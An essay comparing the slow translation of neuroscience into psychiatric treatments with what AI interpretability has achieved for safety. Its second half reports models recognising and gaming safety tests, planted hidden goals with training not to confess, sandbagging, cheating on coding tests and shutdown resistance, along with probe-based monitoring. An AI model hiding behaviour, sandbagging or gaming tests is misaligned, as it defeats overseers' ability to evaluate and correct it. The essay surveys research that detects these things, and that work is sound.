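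In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that all six patients in its trial of a closed-loop system had improved and that five had recovered, within one to eight weeks. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out that the trial had no control group, the team had not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that plans to sell the device. Early results from stimulating area 25 were nearly as good. Zou Zhenjie reported in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026) that no country had yet approved a brain implant for depression.

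### Magnetic stimulation

TMS has done better, and the FDA approved it for depression in 2008. Doctors usually aim it at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps control attention and thinking, and a course takes about six weeks. Among people who have tried three antidepressants without success, only about 17 percent recover.

A team at Stanford redesigned the treatment. Patients have ten short sessions a day for five days and receive 90,000 pulses in total, five times as many as in a standard course of the same type of stimulation. The sessions are about an hour apart because experiments, some on slices of rodent brain, had suggested that connections between cells strengthen more with gaps of that length. The team also uses fMRI to place the coil over the spot in the prefrontal cortex whose activity most consistently falls when activity near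 area 25 rises. Researchers had looked back at earlier patients and found that TMS worked better at such spots (*Research advances in neuronavigated target localization for repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*).

*Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)* (Cole and colleagues, 2022) compared this treatment with a convincing imitation in 29 people whose depression had resisted other treatments. *Stanford neuromodulation therapy for treatment-resistant depression* (Kratter, Austelle and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 48 people. The table shows how many patients recovered, meaning they had few or no symptoms left.

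| Study and time of measurement | Real treatment | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early open-label studies | About 90% | No comparison |
| Cole, at any point in the four weeks after treatment | 79% | 13% |
| Cole, four weeks after treatment | 46% | 0% |
| Kratter, one month after treatment | 50% | 21% |

The 79 percent figure that news reports tend to quote includes people who recovered briefly and then relapsed. The trial also stopped halfway because the results were so good, and trials that stop early for that reason tend to overestimate the benefit. The replication is more believable, and it suggests one extra recovery for every three or four people treated, which is still impressive in patients this ill.

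But the replication came from the same Stanford group, and the difference in recovery was only narrowly statistically significant. Another team tested a very similar five-day treatment in 24 people with bipolar depression and found a large benefit over imitation treatment, according to *Response prediction for repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation treatment*. None of these trials shows how long the benefit lasts.

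### Does the scan help?

If the Stanford treatment works because of the scan, it is one of the best examples of brain imaging leading to a better treatment. But the treatment also has more pulses, more sessions and different spacing, and any of these could explain the results. Cole and colleagues acknowledged that finding out whether the scan matters would require comparing the treatment with and without it.

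The largest trial of scan-guided TMS had discouraging results. Morriss, Briley and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, randomly assigned 255 patients in England to TMS at either a spot chosen from their own brain connections or the standard spot. Both groups improved by about eight points on the Hamilton depression scale and stayed better for six months. The groups differed by only 0.3 points, and the confidence interval ruled out an advantage of more than about two points for the personalised treatment.

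This doesn't settle the question for Stanford's method, because Morriss's team used a different connection to choose the spot, gave 20 sessions over several weeks, and used structural scans to position the coil in both groups. The trial also had no imitation treatment, so some of the eight-point improvement may have come from attention or time. But it shows that choosing a target from a plausible theory about brain connections may add nothing.

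Results for OCD are similar. *Neuroimaging-Guided Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a 2026 review, pooled the randomised trials and found no significant benefit over sham stimulation. Results were somewhat better in trials that chose the target from each patient's own brain connections, but there were too few of these trials to be sure.

TMS may not selectively change the circuit it targets. *Target Engagement in a Head-to-head Clinical Trial* (Baldi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 patients who had stimulation aimed at one of two circuits, one linked to low mood and the other to anxiety. Connectivity fell in both circuits, whichever one the researchers targeted. Patients improved more when the stimulated spot was better connected to the intended circuit. But the size of the change in connectivity did not track their improvement, so, as with aticaprant,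 a measurable change in the brain was a poor guide to whether patients felt better.

### Control that doctors can use

The less precise of these methods tend to be more useful in psychiatry. Optogenetics can control a single type of cell but has treated no psychiatric illness. DBS is accurate to within millimetres, but it requires brain surgery, and the Shanghai team screened 524 people to find 26 for its trial. TMS affects a patch of brain centimetres wide, but it is the one clinics offer, because patients can have it sitting in a chair and go home afterwards. Even so, only one in seven mental health services in England has it, according to Morriss and colleagues.

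Clinical work on optogenetics has advanced furthest in the eye, where the laboratory method happens to suit the illness. Doctors can inject a virus into the eye without opening the skull, light reaches the retina naturally, and a blind retina needs cells that respond to light. To treat depression this way, a surgeon would first need to know which cells to control, and would then have to put a foreign gene and a light source deep into the brain.

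That last requirement would remain even if the surgery were safe. Researchers who switch off a circuit in mice work with nearly identical animals, have often created the fault they then correct, and need the effect to last only as long as the test. Psychiatric patients have unknown faults that probably differ from person to person, and they need to stay well for years. In BROADEN, doctors could stimulate area 25 whenever they liked, but they did not know which patients, if any, were depressed because of activity there.

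## Whether other fields of medicine do better

If the rest of medicine has similar delays and failures, we can learn little about the brain in particular from psychiatry's record. It would still be a warning about how hard it is to turn any laboratory finding into something useful. Medicine's average record is poor, and psychiatry's is somewhat worse on most measures.

### Delays from discovery to use

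Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) took treatments that very widely cited papers from 1990 to 2004 had called effective and searched for the first publication or patent describing each one. The median delay between that first description and the widely cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years, according to results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The delay was about 17 years for treatments that held up in later research and 44 years for those that did not. The second figure is higher partly because substances such as vitamin E had been around for decades before anyone claimed they saved lives.

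Psychiatry falls well within that range. Lithium took 21 years from Cade's paper to FDA approval, the first orexin sleeping pill took 16, and brexanolone took 33. The comparison is rough, because the 24-year figure measures the time from the first description of a substance to a famous paper, not from a discovery about an illness to an approved drug.

It also leaves out every finding that led nowhere. To include those, researchers followed 101 papers from leading basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, that had promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) reports that by October 2002, 27 had led to a randomised trial and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of the five widely. Findings not tested in people within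 10 to 12 years were rarely tested later. Psychiatry's shortage of treatments looks less unusual given that only about one in 20 of these findings, which had seemed ready to use, led to a licensed treatment.

Psychiatry isn't obviously slower at the later stages either. British research on mental health took about nine years to get from publication into clinical guidelines, compared with about 13 for heart disease. According to *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs*, the time from permission to start human trials to the application for approval was 3.8 years for brexanolone and 6.3 for esketamine, although it was 17.7 for the antidepressant gepirone. Most of brexanolone's 33 years had therefore passed before its developer began formal trials.

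### Success rates by field

Few treatments that work in animals reach patients in any field. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* covers 281 treatments whose first animal experiment was at least ten years old. Regulators had approved 5 percent of them.

| Field | Treatments | Reached any human study | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 1% |
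| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 20% |
| Muscles and bones | 13 | 100% | 15% |

The zero for mental health is very weak evidence that psychiatry does worse than average, because the group included only 16 treatments. If each had the average 5 percent chance of approval, there would still be no approvals about 44 percent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 1 percent for circulation. But many of those treatments were probably for stroke or cardiac arrest, in which much of the lasting harm is to the brain.

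The evidence from human trials is better. The approval rates given earlier, 6.2 percent for psychiatric drugs and 9.6 percent for all drugs, come from an industry analysis of 7,455 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, 24 percent of psychiatric drugs moved on from phase 2, the lowest figure among 14 fields and below the average of 30.7 percent. Companies look for the first signs of benefit in phase 2, so one would expect a poor understanding of the illness to do the most damage there.

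But the psychiatric figures rest on only 169 decisions to advance or drop a drug. Even if all 169 had been phase 2 decisions, chance could have moved the 24 percent figure by about six points in either direction. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that estimates of this kind relied on fairly small industry databases that might not be representative. Their own analysis, which used records on more than 21,000 compounds, gave different results in several cases.

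Only cancer drugs had a lower overall success rate than psychiatric ones, yet Paul and Potter list cancer among the fields where researchers understand the disease much better and have many compelling targets. Better understanding evidently doesn't guarantee better odds for each drug. It may give companies more ideas worth trying, and a field with a low success rate can still produce many new drugs if companies test enough candidates.

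Medicine as a whole has also become less efficient at producing new drugs while its science has advanced. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Stricter safety rules and competition from good existing drugs must explain some of that fall, so it doesn't only reflect how well knowledge turns into treatments. There is little sign of a recovery. IQVIA (2026), a consultancy to the drug industry, found that success rates held steady in 2025 but development times matched their longest of the past decade.

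### Chance and observation in other medicine

Other fields of medicine also find drugs by observing their effects. Of the 259 new drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, 75 worked in a way no earlier drug had. Fifty of those were small molecules, the chemical compounds in most pills, and the rest were biologics, mainly proteins such as antibodies. Researchers found 28 of the 50 small molecules by testing compounds for a useful effect without first choosing a target. They found only 17 by starting from a target, although most companies focused on targets at the time.

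Drug company scientists later repeated the count over a longer period, with different definitions, and got nearly the opposite result. Of 113 such drugs approved from 1999 to 2013, 78 were discovered by starting from a target, including 33 biologics. Only eight were discovered by testing large numbers of compounds to see what they did. Another 25 came from chemists who started with a compound whose effects were already known, much as the makers of clozapine had started from imipramine.

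The recount is more convincing as evidence that medicine was moving toward discovering drugs from targets. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before about 1985, when the technology for working from targets arrived. Drugs that came from a target still took a median of 20 years to go from the first published idea to approval, compared with 25 years for the others.

Psychiatry has been slower to make this change. The FDA approved 16 new psychiatric drugs between 2013 and 2024, and 11 of them worked through serotonin, norepinephrine or dopamine, as the 1950s drugs did. Perhaps three of the 16 (esketamine, brexanolone and xanomeline-trospium), or 19 percent, were the first of their kind, compared with 29 percent for all of medicine in the earlier period. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Two of the three also owed a good deal to observations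 in patients.

### How well the drugs work

Leucht, Hierl and colleagues (2012), in *Putting the efficacy of psychiatric and general medicine medication into perspective*, collected existing reviews of placebo-controlled trials for 48 drugs used in 20 general diseases and 16 drugs used in eight psychiatric disorders. To compare the two groups, they converted results given as percentages of patients into effect sizes. Surprisingly, the median effect size was slightly higher for the psychiatric drugs (0.41) than for the general ones (0.37).

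| Treatment | Outcome | Placebo | Drug | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton pump inhibitors for acid reflux | Remission at 8 weeks | 28% | 83% | 1.39 |
| Antipsychotics for schizophrenia | Relapse within about 10 months | 57% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Newer antipsychotics for acute schizophrenia | Response | 24% | 41% | 0.43 |
| Sumatriptan for migraine | Free of pain after 2 hours | 9% | 30% | 0.41 |
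| Paroxetine for depression | Response | 42% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Statins | Heart attacks, strokes and similar events over 5 years | 18% | 14% | 0.15 |

Critics object that this compares unlike things. *Statistically Significant Antidepressant-Placebo Differences on Subjective Symptom-Rating Scales* points out that the small effects in general medicine are mostly on death or heart attacks, whereas antidepressant trials rely on symptom ratings. It argues that antidepressants would show an effect close to zero if judged by suicide attempts. The first point is fair, and Leucht and colleagues themselves warned against treating their review as a strict comparison. The second is less fair, because trials lasting six to eight weeks are too short to reveal much about suicide, and the suffering that the ratings are meant to measure is a large part of the illness.

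The choice of treatments also matters. Leucht and colleagues picked established drugs, whereas *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* covers a much wider range of treatments for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, with a median effect of only 0.28.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychiatric drugs are uniquely weak, but it is compatible with Paul and Potter's complaint that the drugs had not improved.

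Seemüller, Möller and colleagues (2012), in *Is the efficacy of psychopharmacological drugs comparable*, concluded that drugs don't generally work better in fields where doctors know more about the disease and how the drug acts on it, perhaps because many common physical diseases also have several causes. Three of the four researchers had financial ties to drug companies, but the figures support their conclusion.

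General medicine also has drugs that, like aticaprant, change a measurement much more than they help the patient. Leucht, Helfer and colleagues (2015), in *How effective are common medications*, note that statins lower cholesterol by about 30 percent but reduce deaths over five years by only 1.2 percentage points. Metformin strongly lowers blood sugar in diabetes. In one trial in the 2012 review, it also cut deaths from 22 to 15 percent, but the newer analysis used in the 2015 paper found no evidence that it reduced deaths.

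### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's is the standard example of a treatment that came from understanding the disease. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz in Vienna reported that people who had died with Parkinson's had far too little dopamine in part of the brain. In 1961 doctors gave the first patients L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Finding a dose and schedule that worked reliably took most of the decade, and the FDA approved the drug in 1970.

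L-dopa is also unusually effective. In a 42-week trial cited by Leucht and colleagues, patients taking it did 7 points better than those on placebo on the main Parkinson's rating scale, an effect size of 0.93. But brain scans in the trial showed a greater loss of dopamine transporters (proteins that mark the endings of dopamine cells) in patients on the drug. The drug might have been speeding up the disease or only altering the scans, so anyone judging it by the scans alone might have abandoned it.

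Psychiatrists tried to repeat this success. Paul and Potter write that, from the early 1970s, researchers spent almost two decades measuring dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals in patients' blood, urine, spinal fluid and brain tissue, hoping to find groups with a clear shortage or excess. Many small studies reported one, but none of the findings was reliable enough to guide a new treatment.

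### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's researchers had the kind of knowledge that psychiatrists lack. In 1984 they identified amyloid, the protein in the disease's characteristic plaques, and in 1991 they found a mutation in its gene that causes a rare inherited form of the disease. Scans and blood tests can now detect amyloid in living people, sometimes years before symptoms. Paul and Potter call Alzheimer's one of the best examples of how understanding a disease can lead to drugs.

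The drugs have been disappointing. Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, got full FDA approval in 2023, 39 years after the protein's discovery. In its main trial, which enrolled about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease, scores on an 18-point scale worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. The effect size was roughly 0.2, which is smaller than the usual figure for antidepressants.

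*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a 2026 review, is much harsher than Paul and Potter. It cites an analysis of 244 compounds tested between 2002 and 2012, of which one was approved, and a later count of two successes and 98 failures. It says that lecanemab and a similar antibody, donanemab, modestly slow decline in carefully chosen patients, but argues that nobody has confirmed that removing amyloid is what helps an individual patient.

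Paul and Potter reasonably argue that the markers made better trials possible, because companies could choose patients who had amyloid and check whether a drug removed it. But measuring amyloid well doesn't make it a better target for drugs.

### What the faster cases have in common

In the faster cases, researchers generally had a known lesion (damage or loss they could locate), a marker they could measure, and an outcome they could check fairly soon. They had all three for Parkinson's and narcolepsy. Schizophrenia and depression have no known lesion or measurable marker, and the placebo response makes outcome checks unreliable.

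Lithium works well for bipolar disorder, even though the disorder has no known lesion or marker. In nine trials reviewed by Leucht and colleagues, 36 percent of patients on lithium relapsed, compared with 81 percent on placebo, an effect size of 1.12. Some of that difference came from trials that took patients off lithium suddenly, which may itself cause relapses. Without those trials, the effect size is 0.47, still above the median for general medicine. Lithium's developers did have an outcome that was hard to miss, because a return of full mania is obvious to everyone around the patient.

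Sudden injuries, such as burns and head wounds, are the opposite case. Doctors know what the damage is and when it happened, and researchers can inflict something similar on a rat. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, traced 83 drugs for such injuries from rodent studies into human trials. Regulators had approved three of them as new drugs for the injury being studied, and another four with qualifications. Huntington's disease, which Gordon offered as a reason for patience, is similar in that researchers know the exact gene but do not yet have a treatment that works.

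L-dopa also had the advantage of replacing a missing chemical in patients with enough surviving brain cells to use it. A drug that clears amyloid, or one given after a head injury, can't bring back cells that have already died. Knowing what is wrong is most useful when correcting it can still help someone who is already ill, and researchers often can't tell whether it will until they try.

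## What interpretability has so far done for AI safety

Interpretability should meet the same standard as a new drug. It has to make a model safer, or at least improve a decision about one, and it has to do this better than simpler methods would.

The strongest results so far are in detection. Researchers can accurately detect some dangerous properties from a model's internal activity with little computation, and in 2025 they used steering to restore a safety test that had stopped working. Interpretability tools have done less to explain why models misbehave, and ordinary training is still the most dependable way to fix misbehavior.

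### The GPT-4o case

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, defends the field against most of its critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but in August 2025 he largely agreed with them that it had done little for safety. He thought safety had improved mostly through testing models' behaviour, adjusting training by trial and error, and building sound software around the models. He wrote of interpretability's contribution, "I still don't have a success story to point to here."

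His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said. People noticed the problem in the model's answers. Engineers traced the causes without special tools, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy, and nothing inside the model gave an early warning.

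The case shows how developers usually solve such problems, but it was easy for simple methods because the flattery was obvious. Interpretability should be most useful when a model's answers look fine but the model is unsafe. Potts more or less agrees. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on a massive amount of adversarial testing and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

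### A safety test that stopped working

One of those tests gave a misleading result the following month. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

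A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used steering to deal with this. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising a test and subtracted it while Sonnet 4.5 went through the scenarios again. This time the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

This is the best answer to Potts so far. It concerned a leading model shortly before release, and the obvious alternative, writing tests too realistic for the model to recognise as tests, is difficult and will probably get harder. But the 8% figure is uncertain, because subtracting a pattern can disturb a model in other ways. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is checking that the new behaviour isn't just a side effect. The steering also only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher.

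The steering corrected a measurement but did not change the model. It would count as a safety intervention only if Anthropic retrained Sonnet 4.5 or changed how it released the model because of the new figure.

The successful method was also simple. The researchers got their steering pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate tools did no better. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers should try simple methods first.

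Anthropic has kept using internal evidence in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (released in June 2026) to look for things the models did not put into words, such as suspicions that they were being tested, reasoning about how they would be graded, and negative emotions. Nobody can independently check such findings, and Anthropic hedges most of them. Safety assessments therefore already include internal evidence, although nobody yet knows how far to trust it on these questions.

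### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the elaborate tools that did no better on Sonnet 4.5, were the field's main hope for several years. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Another AI model then labels each feature, for example as "criticism of governments", based on the texts that activate it. If this worked perfectly, researchers could read off the concepts a model was using.

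Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped recognise harmful requests. They thought a probe that relied on a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental quirks of its training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training set.

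An ordinary probe, which used all the model's activity at one layer, would rate the harmful prompt higher about 999 times in 1,000 when given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

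The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. The harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe's success was partly due to the autoencoders. But other researchers have found such flaws with simpler methods.

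Most results elsewhere were similar, but not all. Smith and colleagues mention a study of biological misuse in which sparse autoencoders performed slightly better, and work by Apollo Research on deception in which ordinary probes performed better.

According to AI Frontiers, the Google DeepMind team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, so the announcement, like Insel's remarks about his own budget, went against its own interest. It still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The team later blamed its slow progress on measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity instead of whether they helped with a task.

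Automated interpretability scores, another common measure, are no more reliable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced features that in many settings scored similarly to those from trained models. A feature with a convincing label may therefore have nothing to do with what a model has learned.

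The ordinary probe, however, does succeed at detection. The study compared two ways of using a model's internals, so it doesn't show that a probe beats a filter that only reads the text. The probe may be cheaper to run because it uses activity the model computes anyway. Barez and colleagues note that the more robust text filters are slower and more expensive, and Smith and colleagues expected probes to have many practical uses in cheap monitoring. In a real product, where harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate probe could raise more false alarms than true ones, as in screening for schizophrenia.

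### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can't easily test whether a tool finds hidden flaws in a real model, because they don't know which flaws are there. So they plant a flaw in a model and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it. In an early exercise in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal. But people can do each exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

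*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

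| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
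| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the models' internals. The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, helped on some models and hurt on others. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

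Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm. Steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which the agent then wasted time investigating. The other four tools average about three points better than chat alone, far less than the 22 points gained by having a model continue raw text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools, because the three winning techniques had a helper model that wrote a wide variety of prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat. An investigator's success evidently depends as much on how a tool presents its evidence as on what the tool can reveal.

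Sparse autoencoders helped an agent find one planted behaviour but not another. The first was a bias against regulating AI. In one group of models, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about AI governance. Two of the tools that don't use the models' internals did better, finding the bias in 15 of 16 attempts. The second behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue.

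In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The auditors had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers, using conversation, prompts and probes. They caught one but missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three models as sandbaggers.

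The probes did better than the other methods and correctly identified one sandbagger. But they also gave false alarms, because the first team had planted harmless quirks in the models, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust. In a second round, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of the five right. The most useful method was training a model on a single correct answer, which restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

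One team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate for probes, but the exercise shows how much harder detection becomes when auditors have to decide which of several conflicting signals to trust. In the Google DeepMind study, by contrast, the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

A flaw that researchers deliberately train into a model may be unusually easy to find by examining the model's internals. The extra training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current conversation, so investigators can look for concepts that seem out of place. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret, and investigators could find the word by looking for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the prompt. This method may be less useful for ordinary misbehaviour,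 which is usually caused by something in the prompt itself.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out surprising answers and test what caused them. For example, when asked to explain a short program, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

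These experiments gave the researchers a set of known causes on which to test interpretability tools. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. Sometimes it also had one of three internal tools:

- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity
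- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in ordinary sentences

None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 proposed changes for Gemma, the differences in score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all small enough to be chance. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

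This is strong evidence, partly because the researchers had reason to want the tools to succeed. All four had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder. They also found a likely cause of the failure, which is that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

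A test by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that good guesses about why a model behaves as it does are easy to get without such tools. This weakens a common defence of the tools, which is that they suggest explanations researchers can then check in other ways. The test used four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated English prompts with answers still in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, the models named the right cause among their first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

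The study has two important limits. It tested only tools that read a model's activity, not steering or circuit analysis. It also examined only behaviour that an investigator could explain by editing the prompt, so a simpler method was always available. Interpretability might still help where no such experiment is possible, for example in detecting whether a model internally represents that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it. But Karvonen and colleagues reasonably consider the tools' failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones.

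Google DeepMind gives a more favourable account of what internal tools have explained. It credits them with unexpected discoveries, such as that models plan ahead and track which people and things they know about. These are findings about how models work, but some of DeepMind's own best explanations of worrying behaviour came from studying prompts. When its researchers investigated why a model resisted being shut down, they looked for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the resistance.

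### Repairs

Steering seems to be the most direct way to use knowledge of a model's internals to fix its behavior. Barez and colleagues report that it can make models more honest and less sycophantic, and can block some jailbreaks. It takes little compute and no retraining. But a steering pattern derived from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when it stops working. In many settings, telling the model how to behave works better. Barez and colleagues recommend using steering alongside other methods rather than relying on it alone for safety.

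Steering can also have serious side effects. In AuditBench, steering models with an honesty pattern made them say more incriminating things, whether or not those things were true. A developer who measured only how often the models confessed would have thought the steering a success.

Sparse autoencoders may have a better use in removing dangerous knowledge. The PISCES method uses them to find the parts of a model associated with a topic and permanently edits those parts. According to Barez and colleagues, it reduces the model's accuracy on the topic almost to guessing while preserving its other abilities better than competing methods do. Of the work covered here, this comes closest to a treatment designed from a mechanism. However, other attempts to remove knowledge with sparse autoencoders have failed, and some of the knowledge may survive PISCES's edits.

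A simpler approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In one study, models with 6.9 billion parameters that had learned from filtered data still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, which is a demanding test. Filtering requires no understanding of the model's internals, but it has to happen before the main training, so it is expensive and can't help with a model that already exists. PISCES could be valuable for existing models, though a direct comparison of the two methods on the same model would be more convincing than their separate successes.

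Repair is therefore currently the weakest of interpretability's three uses. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o with training and instructions, and the British auditors restored their sandbagging models with one example each. Neither fix required knowing which circuit was at fault, much as Cade could treat patients with lithium without knowing how it worked.

### Practical aims or full understanding

The disappointing results have changed what some leading researchers are trying to do. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, calls this most ambitious vision "probably dead". But in April 2025 Amodei still hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

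Nanda's team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a task on today's models that would show progress on it, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests. The team tries prompts, probes and simple steering first, and develops new methods only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to have them look for a task that would check their ideas after about two weeks.

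The team gives both practical and scientific reasons. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thinks very powerful AI could arrive in two to five. It also doubts that full understanding is achievable. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce a model's activity imperfectly, with no sign that the errors will disappear. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, in which case the experiment doesn't show what the disabled component did. Most existing techniques also struggle with models that reason at length and use other software.

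Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, which is slow and often misleading. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that because future models will differ from today's, someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

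Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one small piece of a language model's behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this in small models it built to be easy to understand, which he admits makes the comparison harder. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of.

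Researchers can misunderstand even very small networks that they study closely. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving networks trained to do a kind of algebra. Researchers published an explanation in 2023, others found it incomplete in 2024 and offered their own, and in 2025 a third group showed that both explanations had left something out. Such revision is normal in science, and each explanation improved on the last, but a safety guarantee would need an explanation known to be complete.

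One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible in principle, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The critic added that if Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, his programme is not so different from the practical one.

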